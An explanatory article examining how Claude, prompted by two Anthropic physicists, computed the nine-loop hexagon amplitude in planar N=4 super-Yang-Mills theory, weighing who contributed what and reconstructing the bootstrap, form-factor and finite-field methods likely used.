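Two physicists at Anthropic, Liam Fitzpatrick and Siddharth Mishra-Sharma, read the post and took up the nine-loop problem. By the end of August they had told von Hippel they had an answer.

Mishra-Sharma, who works on Anthropic's Discovery team, had already written about this way of working. In March, Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, observed that most scientists who use AI agents manage them step by step in a conversation. He described an alternative, in which the scientist sets a high-level goal and lets a team of agents work on it alone, for days if necessary. His advice covered three techniques:

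- **Test oracles** are trusted answers against which an agent can check its programs.
- **Persistent memory** means notes that an agent can return to later in a long job.
- **Orchestration** is the division and coordination of work among agents.

The amplitude problem suits the first technique because physicists had published the correct answers for loops one through eight. A program that gets the eighth loop right has a good chance of getting the ninth right.

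The physicists' prompt was a single sentence, which 新智元 printed in Chinese translation. In that translation, the problem now was to compute the six-particle (hexagon) amplitude in the planar N=4 theory at nine loops. The word "now" suggests that the conversation had begun earlier, perhaps with a discussion of which problem to try.

A specialist would understand the sentence at once, but it does not specify whether to compute MHV or next-to-MHV, whether to give the symbol or the full function, or how to divide out the infinite factor. It also includes no method, file format or test for correctness.

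Claude computed the MHV amplitude and, as 新智元 reported, delivered it in a format that Dixon's group had established. Dixon guessed that this was a courtesy to his group. Claude could have found all these conventions in the published papers. The physicists may also have settled some of them in other messages, since neither 新智元 nor 张 described the whole conversation.

### "I'm going to sleep"

After giving Claude the problem, one of the physicists wrote that he was going to sleep and would be away for several hours. He instructed Claude to keep working unless he told it to stop, and to report its progress every four to six hours.

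This message changed how Claude worked, although it contains no physics. A language model normally answers and then waits for the user to reply. If it stops in the evening with a question or a partial result, the work stops until the next morning. The physicist told Claude in advance to carry on, so it did not need his approval for each step. The regular reports let him follow the work and step in if it went wrong.

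Reporters described the later messages slightly differently. According to 张, the team only asked for progress reports every few hours. Antipov (2026), writing for the Russian news site SecurityLab in *Claude самостоятельно решил задачу квантовой физики за прежним пределом человеческих расчётов*, reported that the physicists "mostly" told Claude to continue and sometimes asked how it was getting on, which leaves room for a few messages of another kind. If someone had told Claude which constraint to apply next, for example, the claim that it worked almost alone would be much weaker. None of these reports mentions a hint about the physics. Von Hippel described the work as done "without a lot of guidance", which also allows for some guidance.

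### Claude Science

The physicists gave Claude the problem in Claude Science, an application that Anthropic had released on 30 June 2026. In it, Claude can write and run programs, study the results, correct its own mistakes and work on one task for a long time. Antipov explained that the user sets the final goal, and the system divides it into steps and carries them out.

These abilities matter for the bootstrap because each stage builds on the one before. A model that could only write text might describe the method correctly, but it could not solve a system of equations with tens of thousands of unknowns or catch a sign error by running its own program at a lower loop order.

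Claude Science is a desktop application that runs analyses on the user's own computer. A University of Virginia researcher tried it on the day of its release, giving it a literature review and a small data project that had been waiting for more than a year, and wrote about the results in *Test Driving Claude Science* (2026). Claude Science worked for a couple of hours without help. It did not get everything right at the first attempt, but the researcher called it a "step change".

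The literature review matters because the instructions for the nine-loop calculation are spread over many papers. Claude may have known them from training, but it could also have looked up details as it worked.

Anthropic also promoted the application as a way to trace every step from raw data to finished figure. *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now* (Buntz, 2026) shows an example from the product page, where a user can click on part of a figure to comment on it and edit the code that produced it in the same window.

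The nine-loop job was far larger than these examples. It took days, and the direct calculation ran on 96 processor cores, many more than an ordinary desktop computer has, so someone presumably had to give Claude access to such a machine.

The application used Claude Fable 5.1. Von Hippel stressed that Anthropic had not used an internal model, and when he wrote this, on 25 September, anyone could pay to use Fable 5.1. But 新智元 gave its release date as 1 September, a few days after the physicists told von Hippel they had finished. If that date is right, the two physicists used the model shortly before the public could, which gave them an advantage over outside academics in August.

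### Who did what

新智元 reported that Claude needed only one prompt. 张 wrote, more carefully, that the team started the calculation with a one-sentence prompt. The table shows what else went into the work.

| Contribution | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Proposing the nine-loop problem as a test of AI | Volovich and von Hippel |
| Choosing it from von Hippel's list | Fitzpatrick and Mishra-Sharma, possibly after discussing it with Claude |
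| Developing the methods and publishing the lower-loop results | Dixon and other physicists, from 2011 on |
| Providing the model, the software and probably the hardware | Anthropic |
| Stating the problem | Fitzpatrick and Mishra-Sharma |
| Telling Claude to continue and to report | Fitzpatrick and Mishra-Sharma |
| Planning the calculation, writing and running the programs, correcting errors | Claude |
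| Deciding to calculate the amplitude a second way | Unclear |
| Asking Dixon to check the answer | Anthropic's team |

Claude received at least two messages, both printed by 新智元, so "a single prompt" is not literally true. The phrase is more accurate if it means that the physicists stated the problem once and didn't say how to solve it. That matches all the reports, with one possible exception.

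The second calculation is the exception. Claude obtained the amplitude both directly and through the form factor, and the agreement between the two results is among the best evidence that the answer is correct. Neither 张 nor 新智元 reported whether Claude chose to repeat the work by a different method or the physicists asked it to. Choosing to do so would show some scientific judgement. If the physicists asked, they supplied an important part of the plan and gave Claude at least two tasks.

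The messages telling Claude to continue probably mattered less. Anyone could have sent them, as could a simple program. Buntz quoted Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, who no longer writes prompts for Claude. "My job is to write loops," Cherny said, meaning sets of instructions that a computer repeats, not the loops of an amplitude. Fitzpatrick and Mishra-Sharma seem to have done by hand what such a loop could have done.

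A person who reads a report and replies "continue" has decided not to intervene. If Claude reported every four to six hours for a week, the two physicists would have had 28 to 42 chances to intervene. Both were trained to notice when a calculation was going badly. A user without that training could have sent the same messages but might have missed a serious mistake.

The choice of problem probably helped more than any later message. The nine-loop calculation had a clear recipe and a long series of known answers to test programs against. Von Hippel noted that it was also particularly easy to verify. The other problems on his list may not have all these advantages. He advised the physicists to talk to a specialist before trying one, partly to make sure they understood the problem and had a plan for checking the result. They had contacted Dixon only after Claude finished.

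It would also help to know how many attempts the physicists made, because a model that succeeds the first time is more useful than one that succeeds once in ten tries, even if the successful conversations look the same. Neither 张 nor 新智元 mentioned failed attempts or ruled them out.

### The unseen logs

The logs would settle most of these questions, because they would contain every message from the physicists, every program Claude ran and every mistake it had to correct. Von Hippel had not seen them when he wrote about the result for Anthropic, which paid him for his time. He explained on 4gravitons that he would have asked for the logs if he had been suspicious, and gave several reasons why he was not.

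Some of them came from his conversations with the physicists. The physicists could look up details on the spot when he asked, and they did not seem to be pushing a polished story. He also found nothing outlandish in their account. The recipe is not easy, but he already believed the best scientific AI systems could follow such a recipe consistently. He doubted that these systems could have done so six months earlier, about when Mishra-Sharma published his advice on long-running agents.

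His other reason was that Fable 5.1 is available to the public, so other scientists would soon try similar problems and expose any exaggeration.

That is a good reason to believe that the model can do this kind of work, but it is less help in finding out what happened in August. If another group gives Claude the same sentence and gets the nine-loop amplitude, it will have shown that one sentence can be enough, but not whether Fitzpatrick and Mishra-Sharma gave Claude any extra help. If the other group fails, it will be hard to tell whether the original account left something out or Claude was lucky the first time.

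Anthropic has published much of the other evidence. According to Antipov, it released the complete results, a set of reference values and a description of the checks, but not the programs Claude wrote for the calculation. Other physicists can therefore test the amplitude against everything they know about it, but they cannot rerun Claude's calculation or check the code for errors. They would have to write their own programs.

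## The direct calculation of the amplitude

Claude calculated the nine-loop amplitude twice. The direct calculation used a bootstrap of the six-particle amplitude itself, a method that physicists had last used in 2019 to reach seven loops. Dixon and Liu obtained the eighth loop through antipodal duality, so Claude extended the older method by two loops. According to the published accounts, only Claude's second calculation used the duality.

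张 reported that Claude followed the bootstrap as Dixon and others had developed it. Antipov described the same procedure in outline. Neither listed the constraints Claude used or said how many unknowns remained after each one. The 2019 method shows what the main steps must have been, and its counts allow rough estimates for nine loops, but this is a reconstruction, and Claude may have taken the steps in a different order or found shortcuts.

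### Python and SymPy

Claude wrote the program in Python with SymPy, a free library for symbolic mathematics that works with formulas and exact fractions. Ordinary numerical programs would round one third to 0.3333, and after millions of steps the rounding errors could hide the exact rational numbers that the bootstrap is meant to find. The calculation ran for about a week on 96 processor cores and cost around $100.

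Specialists have tended to use commercial software for this work. In *Category Archives*, a collection of his blog posts, von Hippel recalled that Dixon worked in Maple on a laptop and was usually far ahead, while von Hippel ran Mathematica overnight on a cluster of twenty machines. An AI system has a practical reason to choose differently. In *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You'd Like*, von Hippel (2026) guessed that the language model involved in an earlier physics result had simplified its formulas with SymPy, since such systems can usually write and run Python. He also warned readers not to imagine the AI reasoning its way through the algebra, because the model has to write a correct program to do the algebra instead.

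SymPy is slow for very large jobs because it is written in Python. A full table of coefficients for 100,000 equations in 100,000 unknowns has ten billion entries, far more than SymPy's standard equation solver can handle. Claude therefore probably used SymPy for the formulas and wrote its own routines for the largest systems. Finite-field arithmetic, which Dixon's group had used for the eight-loop calculations, would have been an obvious choice for those routines.

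### Building the functions

A direct bootstrap starts by building the space of candidate functions, one weight at a time. At weight 1 there are three functions, ln a, ln b and ln c. A function of weight 2 has nine derivatives, one for each letter of the alphabet, and each must be a combination of those three logarithms, which gives 27 unknown coefficients. Most choices of coefficients fail, either because the mixed second derivatives are unequal or because they break the Steinmann relations. Six independent solutions remain as candidates for the one-loop amplitude.

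The same step leads from weight 2 to weight 3, and so on. The program also has to calculate how each new function behaves in the limits used later.

If the growth seen through weight 12 continued, there would be nearly 60,000 functions of weight 17. Each function of weight 18 has nine derivatives, so it would have about half a million unknown coefficients before any equations were applied.

The amplitude is much more restricted than a general function of weight 18, and a program can use this from the start. The rule for final letters removes three of the nine derivatives. Symmetry relates the remaining six, so only two are independent:

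dE = P d ln((1 − u)/u) + Q d ln y_u + (the same terms with u, v and w rotated)

At one loop, P is ln u and Q is zero. At nine loops, both have weight 17. Mirror reflection leaves E unchanged but reverses the sign of ln y_u, so it must also reverse the sign of Q and leave P unchanged. Swapping v and w must also leave P unchanged. P, Q and the value of E at one point determine the whole amplitude.

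Seven derivatives reduce the amplitude to weight 11, which the published catalogue covers. According to SLAC, the catalogue's definitions and the amplitudes that use them take up only 80 megabytes. There are 9⁷ possible sequences of seven letters, almost 4.8 million, but the corresponding derivatives cannot all be independent because they are combinations of the weight-11 functions. Judging by the counts at weights 10 and 12, there are only about 2,000 of these functions.

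Claude may not have built every function of weight 18. Caron-Huot and colleagues observed that the number of functions left after repeated differentiation stops growing at about half the amplitude's weight. At nine loops that would be weight 9, and the published catalogue extends well beyond that. A program could therefore build the amplitude from both ends, as Dixon and Li had just done for their form factor. Either method would fit the published descriptions of Claude's work.

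### How many unknowns

The count of candidates tells one how much the constraints still have to do once the functions exist. Extending the trends in the 2019 counts to nine loops gives the following rough figures:

| Unknowns remaining after | Six loops, 2019 | Nine loops, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Building the function space | 3,692 | 100,000 |
| Symmetry | 567 | 14,000 |
| Final-letter condition | 236 | 5,500 |
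| Collinear limit | 6 | under 200 |

The last estimate is the least certain. Caron-Huot and colleagues started with thousands of free parameters and reported fewer than 20 left at this stage for both six and seven loops. The figure in the table is based on the assumption that this number at most triples with each further loop.

The multi-Regge limit should remove most of the rest. Physicists have a general formula for the amplitude in this limit, but they must convert it into polylogarithms at each new loop order. SLAC's files contain the converted results only through eight loops, so Claude would have had to produce the nine-loop version.

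Even this step would not eliminate functions like Z, which vanish in both the collinear and the multi-Regge limits. There had been one such function at six loops and three by eight loops, so Claude probably faced several at nine.

### Outside data for the last coefficients

The near-collinear expansion, which fixed the coefficient of Z in 2019, would be much longer at nine loops because the program has to expand each excitation's contribution to a higher power of the coupling.

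Testing the amplitude at the origin, where u, v and w all approach zero, takes less computation, and Dixon and Liu had relied on this test at eight loops. Physicists have had an exact formula for the amplitude there since 2020. It is valid at any coupling, and expanding it gives a nine-loop prediction.

Another prediction was already available at nine loops. For certain momenta, the polygon of the equivalent Wilson loop almost crosses itself. The amplitude then contains powers of ln δ, where δ measures how close the polygon comes to crossing itself. A known formula gives the terms with these logarithms, and SLAC's page has a file with all of them through 20 loops. Claude could have used the nine-loop terms to remove unknowns, or kept them to test the finished amplitude.

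The published accounts do not specify which of these predictions Claude used to fix coefficients. A prediction used this way is a weaker test of the answer.

### From the symbol to the full function

Even if these steps produced the correct symbol, the amplitude would still be incomplete, because the symbol omits terms that contain constants such as ζ₂. In the *China Science Daily* report *我国科学家借助新方法与AI，突破最大超对称杨–米尔斯理论高圈计算难关*, 韩 (2026) described Anthropic's nine-loop result as a function. Claude therefore had to find the constants too.

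The one-loop amplitude shows how this works. Suppose one knows its derivatives but not its value c at u = v = w = 1. Along the line where u = v and w = 1, integrating the derivatives gives

E⁽¹⁾(u, u, 1) = c + 2 Li₂(1 − 1/u)

As u goes to zero, this approaches

c − ln²u − 2ζ₂

The far end of the line lies in the collinear limit, where the five-particle amplitude requires −ln²u − 2ζ₂. So c must be zero.

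At nine loops, the unknown value has weight 18. Mathematicians expect 65 independent multiple zeta values at that weight, compared with 37 at weight 16, which was enough for eight loops. SLAC's conversion table for these constants stops at weight 16, so Claude would have needed to extend it or find another source. The coaction principle rules out many possible constants, but the functions from weight 11 to weight 18 also need values.

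The polylogarithms are simpler along a line, where only one variable changes. On the line above, and on the similar line where only u varies, the amplitude reduces to harmonic polylogarithms, a standard family of functions of one variable. SLAC's page gives the amplitude on both lines through eight loops. A program can integrate along a line, compare the result with a known limit at the other end, and solve for the missing constants in the same way as for c.

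### The files

Claude delivered the result in the format that Dixon's group uses. That format goes back at least to the five-loop calculation, for which SLAC's *Hexagon bootstrapping with Steinmann* supplied a basis of functions through weight 10. The five-loop amplitude has weight 10, so it could be written directly in that basis. Later amplitudes have higher weights than the basis covers, so a nine-loop file would contain seventh derivatives written in terms of weight-11 functions, plus the values at u = v = w = 1 needed to integrate back up to weight 18.

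The format lets other physicists load the answer into programs they already have. Anthropic put the files on Zenodo, a public repository for research data, and also published reference values. Users can compare these with their own evaluation of the amplitude to check that they have read the files correctly.

张 said that there were more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients and that all of them agreed between the two routes. 新智元 reported far more terms, 30 billion, for just one part of the answer. The two figures are compatible if the 100,000 coefficients belong to the nested form, where each coefficient multiplies a function from the catalogue that can expand into a huge number of words.

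新智元 did not say which part has 30 billion terms, but it is almost certainly the amplitude's symbol on the surface where antipodal duality holds. There, the symbol has about 93 million terms at seven loops and 1.67 billion at eight, an increase by a factor of 18. Another factor of 18 gives 30 billion. The pattern continues at ten loops, where 韩 reported 538,819,472,142 terms for the corresponding form factor, calculated by Song He's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The complete symbol, which includes the y letters, would be even longer.

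### Why one mistake can spoil the answer

Han noted that the steps of such a calculation depend on each other, so a local error can affect everything after it. In the bootstrap, a wrong entry at weight 5 carries into the derivatives of functions at weight 6, then those at weight 7, and eventually thousands of functions at weight 18.

Some errors show up quickly. If a program changes a sign in u ⊗ v + v ⊗ u, the mixed derivatives no longer match and no function has that symbol. A few steps later, the equations may have no solution. Claude could have seen this and gone back to look for the mistake.

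Other errors leave the equations solvable. Older papers work with the remainder function R, the correction to the BDS formula, and to use their results one has to convert them. In the 2019 conventions, the two-loop formula is

E⁽²⁾ = R⁽²⁾ + ½ (E⁽¹⁾)² − 2ζ₂ E⁽¹⁾

If a program leaves out the last term, it still passes both of the obvious tests. The symbol is correct because a constant times a function has no symbol, and the value at u = v = w = 1 is correct because E⁽¹⁾ is zero there. The result is wrong elsewhere, for example in the collinear limit, where it is off by a term proportional to ζ₂ ln²u. If nobody checks that limit at two loops, the error can carry over into the predictions the program uses at higher loops.

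This kind of mistake is easy to make because conventions vary across the literature. Many earlier papers expand the amplitude in a coupling equal to 2g², which changes every nine-loop coefficient by a factor of 512. The finite function has also had several normalizations, and the one used for the five-loop calculation still contains the 8ζ₃² that the 2019 version removes at three loops. SLAC's page links to files from both periods, to older ones that do not satisfy the Steinmann relations, and to newer ones labeled "newest cosmic normalization", which makes the space of functions slightly smaller. Each set is consistent by itself, but a program that mixes two of them without converting will produce nonsense, possibly several weights later.

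SLAC's pages provide tables of functions and results, but not the programs to generate them. The papers explain the principles and many of the formulas. Claude had to decide for itself how to choose a basis, store the functions and solve the equations, and it had to write the code.

Claude could check its programs against the lower-loop amplitudes before the long final run. Antipov reported that the programs reproduced the eight-loop result, a test that would expose most errors in signs, letters and normalization. That test can't check the constants of weight 17 and 18, which have no counterpart in the published eight-loop answer, or any new functions like Z that may appear at nine loops. Similarly, a program tested through five loops in 2019 would have passed every test and then failed to give a unique answer at six.

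The reports by 张, 新智元 and Antipov don't describe any specific errors, dead ends or corrections. Claude very likely made some mistakes in writing such a program, and knowing how many and what kind would help a lot in judging how reliably it could do similar work.

Anthropic has not released the code, so outsiders cannot see which published tables Claude loaded, which conventions it chose, or whether the direct calculation shared any code with the one through the form factor.

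## The second calculation, through the form factor

Claude's second calculation started with the three-gluon form factor and converted it into the six-particle amplitude through antipodal duality, under which the symbol of one is the symbol of the other read backwards. Dixon and Liu had reached eight loops this way, but they already had the form factor. Nobody had published a nine-loop form factor by August 2026, so Claude had to compute one first. The form factor is easier to bootstrap than the amplitude because it has six letters instead of nine and no square roots.

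### Equations in place of integrals

Claude calculated the form factor without evaluating the integral for any nine-loop Feynman diagram, 新智元 reported. A textbook calculation would require drawing every such diagram and evaluating its integral over 36 variables.

This is normal for a bootstrap. Dixon (2023), in *Antipodal (Self-)Duality*, listed "No explicit Feynman integrands or integrals" as a feature of the method. He presented it as a step towards calculating amplitudes without expanding in loops. *Antipodal (Self)-Duality in Planar N=4 Super-Yang-Mills Theory* (2023), the abstract of the same talk, also applies the description to form factors.

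In place of integrals, the program solves linear equations for the coefficients of the words. The one-loop form factor is small enough to show how. Its words have two letters. The first must be a, b or c and the last must be d, e or f. The letter d can't stand next to a, e can't stand next to b, and f can't stand next to c. Six words remain:

a ⊗ e, a ⊗ f, b ⊗ d, b ⊗ f, c ⊗ d, c ⊗ e

Each word gets an unknown coefficient. The first two, a ⊗ e and a ⊗ f, have coefficients x and y. Because u + v + w = 1, the letters satisfy ef = 1 + a, so the sum a ⊗ e + a ⊗ f equals a ⊗ (1 + a), which is the symbol of the function Li₂(−a) + ln a ln(1 + a). Neither word is the symbol of a function by itself, so a combination of just these two must have x = y. This is a linear equation, and every other rule of the bootstrap also becomes one or more linear equations.

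The form factor must also stay the same when u, v and w change places. This makes all six coefficients equal and leaves one unknown number.

The duality can supply it, if one uses it in the opposite direction from Dixon and Liu. The one-loop amplitude contains the word û ⊗ d̂. Since b̂ĉ = 1/û², this is the same as

−½ b̂ ⊗ d̂ − ½ ĉ ⊗ d̂

To translate the first word, one reverses it and replaces d̂ with a and b̂ with e². The square gives a factor of 2, and the result is −a ⊗ e. All six coefficients are therefore −1.

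At nine loops the words have eighteen letters and the equations involve far more unknowns. Claude reduced the number of unknowns with the same two tools, symmetry and the duality.

### 1.85 million unknowns

The established method would have needed 1.85 million unknowns at nine loops, and 新智元 reported that the resulting system was too big to fit in memory.

The unknowns are not the coefficients of individual words, which number in the billions. The likely model is the matrix that Dixon and Li had used to join the front and back halves of their words:

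form factor = Σ Mᵢⱼ Aᵢ ⊗ Bⱼ

Here the Aᵢ are low-weight functions, the Bⱼ are combinations of letters for the ends of the words, and the numbers Mᵢⱼ are the unknowns. Dixon and Li's form factor belongs to the same restricted space of functions as the one Claude needed, so the two counts are roughly comparable. The nine-loop figure is about three times their eight-loop figure of 602,485, a little below the fourfold growth that Cai and colleagues had expected.

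To solve such a system, a program can write it as a table with a column for each unknown and a row for each equation, with at least as many rows as columns. A square table for 1.85 million unknowns has 3.4 trillion entries. At 8 bytes each, they take up about 27 terabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary server.

Claude changed its approach and reduced the number of unknowns to 76,000. A square table of that size has 5.8 billion entries and takes up about 46 gigabytes, which would fit on a well-equipped workstation. The reduction in time is even greater. The standard way to solve linear equations is to use one equation to remove an unknown from the others, then repeat. For a full table, the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, so cutting the unknowns by a factor of 24 cuts the steps by a factor of about 14,000.

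These figures are upper bounds, because most entries in a real system of this kind are zero. An equation like x = y involves only two of the 1.85 million unknowns. If each equation contained a hundred unknowns, a program that stored only the nonzero entries and their positions would need just over 2 gigabytes for the larger system.

But the zeros tend to disappear as the program works. Suppose two of the equations are

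x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 0

x₁ + x₄ + x₅ = 0

Subtracting one equation from the other removes x₁ and leaves x₂ + x₃ − x₄ − x₅ = 0, which has four unknowns where each original equation had three. After many thousands of such steps, each remaining equation can contain almost all the remaining unknowns. This is probably how a system that starts at a few gigabytes outgrows a computer's memory. Choosing well which unknown to remove next slows this growth but rarely prevents it.

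### What the duality supplied

新智元 credited the reduction to symmetry and antipodal duality together. Symmetry alone would leave roughly a sixth of the unknowns, or about 310,000, because the form factor must be the same for all six orderings of u, v and w. The duality must then have removed about three-quarters of those to reach 76,000.

Claude used the duality while the form factor was still unknown, whereas Dixon and Liu had used it only to convert a finished one. 新智元 wrote that Claude first used the duality to "guess" part of the answer (quotation marks in the original).

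The duality can only translate what is already known about the amplitude, and the nine-loop amplitude was also unknown, unless Claude took it from the direct calculation. Neither 新智元 nor 张 explained what Claude used as input. A few inputs are possible, and they differ in how much they reveal about the nine-loop answer.

Claude could have found every allowed ending for the form factor, the Bⱼ in the formula above, from the catalogue of functions for the amplitude. The duality reverses words, so the last nine letters of a form-factor word come from the first nine letters of an amplitude word. Those first nine letters must belong to functions of weight 9, and the catalogue published by SLAC goes up to weight 11. A program could take the weight-9 functions, restrict them to the surface where the duality holds, and reverse them, without any information about nine loops.

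This seems the most natural approach, and it would make the matrix of unknowns smaller from the start. It fits the phrase "part of the answer" loosely, because it gives the pieces the answer is built from but none of the coefficients.

Actual nine-loop coefficients could have come from limits in which physicists can predict the amplitude at every order. One of these is the multi-Regge limit, where û approaches 1 while v̂ and ŵ shrink in proportion to 1 − û. Part of this limit lies on the surface: if the square roots of v̂/(1 − û) and ŵ/(1 − û) add up to 1, then Δ is zero to leading order, as the duality requires. Claude could have worked out the amplitude there, translated it through the duality and used it to fix some of the unknowns in the form factor.

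The input could also have come from Claude's own direct calculation, but if Claude had used the complete nine-loop amplitude, there would have been nothing left to solve. At ten loops, 韩 reported, Song He's group computed the amplitude's symbol first and then used the duality to get the form factor. Claude still had 76,000 unknowns after using the duality, so it evidently did not start from the finished amplitude.

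The second calculation could still have borrowed a partial result, such as the coefficients of a few families of words that the direct calculation had already fixed. 张 described the two routes as independent, which suggests that it did not. But he did not describe the inputs, and neither he nor 新智元 said which calculation Claude finished first. The agreement between the routes is weaker evidence if one supplied data to the other.

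Using the duality as an input was risky because it was unproved and physicists had checked it only through eight loops. However, the solution also had to satisfy the other physical rules. If the duality had failed at nine loops, the values it supplied would most likely have contradicted those rules, leaving the equations with no solution. 新智元 reported that the rules instead eliminated the 76,000 unknowns in successive rounds until exactly one solution was left.

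It is unclear which rules did this. At eight loops, fixing the last few unknowns required predictions for the form factor when two gluons are almost parallel. Claude would have had to expand those predictions to nine loops or find a substitute.

The reduction is also the most inventive step in the published accounts of Claude's work. Claude used an existing relation at an earlier stage than Dixon's group had, which is a partial exception to von Hippel's conclusion on 4gravitons that the ninth loop needed no new technique. The physicists may have suggested this, so it is hard to judge without the logs whether it was Claude's own idea.

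### Calculating with remainders

Claude used finite-field arithmetic throughout, as Dixon's group had at eight loops. In this method, a program works with whole numbers and keeps only their remainders after division by a large prime. Claude could repeat the calculation with several such primes.

Ordinary fractions would have been too slow. Adding 1/3, 1/7 and 1/11 gives 131/231, and after thousands of steps a single entry can have hundreds of digits. Remainders are always smaller than the prime, so every entry takes the same small amount of memory.

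Suppose the prime is 101 and the equation is 3x = 2. Among the whole numbers from 0 to 100, the solution is x = 68, because 3 × 68 = 204, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 101. Any equation of this kind has exactly one such solution, provided the number in front of x is not a multiple of 101. A program can therefore add, subtract, multiply, divide and solve systems of equations in the usual way.

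To recover the fraction, one looks for a small numerator and denominator that give the same remainder. Multiplying 68 by 1, 2 and 3 gives the remainders 68, 35 and 2. The last remainder is small, so 3x = 2 and x = 2/3. In practice a program uses a version of Euclid's algorithm, which finds the fraction quickly even when the prime is large.

The recovery is reliable only if the fraction's numerator and denominator are small enough for the prime. If both are below the square root of half the prime, which is about 7 for 101, no other fraction within that limit has the same remainder. The numbers in 12/17 are too large. Its remainder modulo 101 is 72, but −1/7 has the same remainder and is simpler, so a program would return −1/7.

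Solving the equations again modulo a second prime, 103, shows that the guess of −1/7 is wrong. The program gets 31, the remainder of the true fraction 12/17, whereas −1/7 would give 44. The two remainders together are enough to correct the guess. The only positive whole number below 101 × 103 = 10,403 that leaves remainder 72 modulo 101 and 31 modulo 103 is 7,344. The limit for 10,403 is about 72, and 12 and 17 are both below it, so the program now recovers 12/17.

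Repeating the calculation with a different prime also catches errors. Modulo 101, an equation such as 202x = 5 becomes 0 = 5, because 202 is a multiple of 101, and the program would wrongly report no solution. With another prime, the problem disappears. If a faulty memory chip or a rare programming error changes one remainder, the two primes will almost never give the same fraction.

This check confirms that the program solved the equations correctly, but other tests have to show that the equations themselves were right. If Claude had written down a rule with the wrong sign, every prime would have led to the same wrong fraction.

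The form factor's coefficients are easier to recover than general fractions. Dixon's collaborators published the symbol from one to seven loops in the dataset *Symbol Representation of the Three Gluon Form Factor* (2024), which uses the square roots of the original letters a, b and c. Each a, b or c in a word therefore doubles its coefficient. At two loops, the terms 4 b ⊗ d ⊗ d ⊗ d and 2 b ⊗ b ⊗ b ⊗ d get the coefficients 8 and 16. With this choice every coefficient is a whole number, and one can read it directly from its remainder modulo a prime. A ten-digit prime is enough for any whole number between about −500 million and 500 million, but only for fractions whose numerator and denominator have at most four or five digits.

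Claude could have tested its solver on this dataset. It could not have taken the eighth loop from the same source, but the published eight-loop amplitude, restricted to the surface and reversed, would have worked just as well.

### Thirty billion terms

Once Claude had the form factor, it still had to reverse the words. On the surface where the duality holds, the result has more than 30 billion terms, compared with 1.67 billion at eight loops.

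The letters alone in a list of 30 billion eighteen-letter words would take up 540 gigabytes. If Claude had divided its words into sections as Dixon and Liu did, the largest section would have had about 1.7 billion terms, as many as the entire eight-loop symbol.

The calculation is shorter if the form factor is stored as front and back halves. Reversing Aᵢ ⊗ Bⱼ gives the reverse of Bⱼ followed by the reverse of Aᵢ, and the numbers Mᵢⱼ don't change. A program only has to reverse each half and translate its letters, without writing out the full symbol. Claude may have expanded the symbol only to count its terms or to compare it with something else.

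The 2024 dataset uses a related form of compression. It stores the seven-loop symbol with the last four letters grouped into a small number of allowed combinations, which shortens the list considerably. The largest file in the dataset is 221 megabytes. Writing out every letter of the seven-loop symbol's 93 million words would take about 1.3 gigabytes.

The rules for neighbouring letters explain why the number of terms grows about eighteenfold with each loop. Any of a, b and c can follow any other, and each can also be followed by two of the letters d, e and f. After d, the next letter can only be b, c or another d, and the same pattern holds for e and f. Let Pₙ be the number of allowed words of n letters that end in a, b or c, and Qₙ the number that end in d, e or f. Then

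Pₙ₊₁ = 3Pₙ + 2Qₙ

Qₙ₊₁ = 2Pₙ + Qₙ

Every word starts with a, b or c, so P₁ = 3 and Q₁ = 0. The words of an L-loop form factor have 2L letters and end in d, e or f, so there are at most Q₂ₗ of them. At one loop this gives the six words found above. For long words, each extra letter multiplies the count by 2 + √5, or about 4.24. Each extra loop adds two letters, so it multiplies the count by the square of that, about 17.9.

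| Loops | Words that the neighbour rules allow | Terms in the symbol | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 189,737,958 | 92,954,568 | 49.0% |
| 8 | 3,404,709,510 | 1,671,656,292 | 49.1% |
| 9 | 61,095,033,222 | more than 30 billion | about 49% |
| 10 | 1,096,305,888,486 | 538,819,472,142 | 49.1% |

The seven- and eight-loop counts come from Dixon's group, and the ten-loop count comes from He's group. At each of these orders, slightly less than half of the allowed words have a nonzero coefficient. The same share at nine loops would give almost exactly 30 billion terms, which fits the number reported for Claude's result. A serious error in the equations would probably have changed the number of zeros, although a correct count does not prove that the coefficients are right.

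The 30 billion coefficients follow from the 76,000 numbers that Claude solved for. On average, each number corresponds to about 400,000 terms, so a single wrong value could have caused errors in a large part of the symbol.

### From the surface to the whole amplitude

The converted result covers only a surface, and the amplitude depends on three independent ratios. When the form factor's ratios are all equal to 1/3, for example, the formula for û gives

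û = (1/3 × 1/3) / (2/3 × 2/3) = 1/4

and v̂ and ŵ have the same value. Along the line where û, v̂ and ŵ are equal, Δ is (1 − û)²(1 − 4û), so the surface meets this line only at 1/4 and at 1. The form factor gives no direct information about the amplitude at û = v̂ = ŵ = 1/2, or anywhere else on the line.

The missing information is in the words with y letters. These words vanish on the surface, so two functions can agree everywhere on it and differ elsewhere.

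To extend the result beyond the surface, Claude would have needed both a longer version of Dixon and Liu's eight-loop procedure and outside data. The form factor can't determine the coefficients of functions that vanish on the whole surface, and there were already three such functions at eight loops.

Neither 新智元 nor 张 described this step. Claude may have repeated Dixon and Liu's procedure and obtained the whole amplitude a second time. Or it may have stopped at the surface, in which case it could have taken the amplitude from the direct route, set the y letters to 1, and compared the remaining words with the reversed form factor. That would have been much less work, but the words with y letters would have come only from the direct route.

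The reported agreement of more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients between the two routes does not show whether Claude extended the second result beyond the surface. Claude must have done so if the coefficients describe the amplitude for all values of û, v̂ and ŵ, but had no need to if they describe it only on the surface.

The constants raise a similar difficulty. The figures for the form-factor route are only for the symbol. The duality does not cover terms with π, so even a complete nine-loop form factor would not have given Claude every constant in the amplitude. Claude would have had to find the rest from the collinear limit and the amplitude's other known limits, or take them from the direct calculation.

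## Running time, hardware and cost

Claude finished the nine-loop calculation less than a month after von Hippel's challenge. The two routes together cost a few thousand dollars at the prices an ordinary customer would pay. Most of that was for the language model, and only a small part was for running the programs it wrote.

### Three weeks in August

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Von Hippel publishes the challenge |
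| Unknown, probably by 24 August | Claude starts work |
| End of August | Fitzpatrick and Mishra-Sharma tell von Hippel they have an answer |
| 1 September | Anthropic's team asks Dixon to check it, and Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 |
| 25 September | Anthropic publishes the result |

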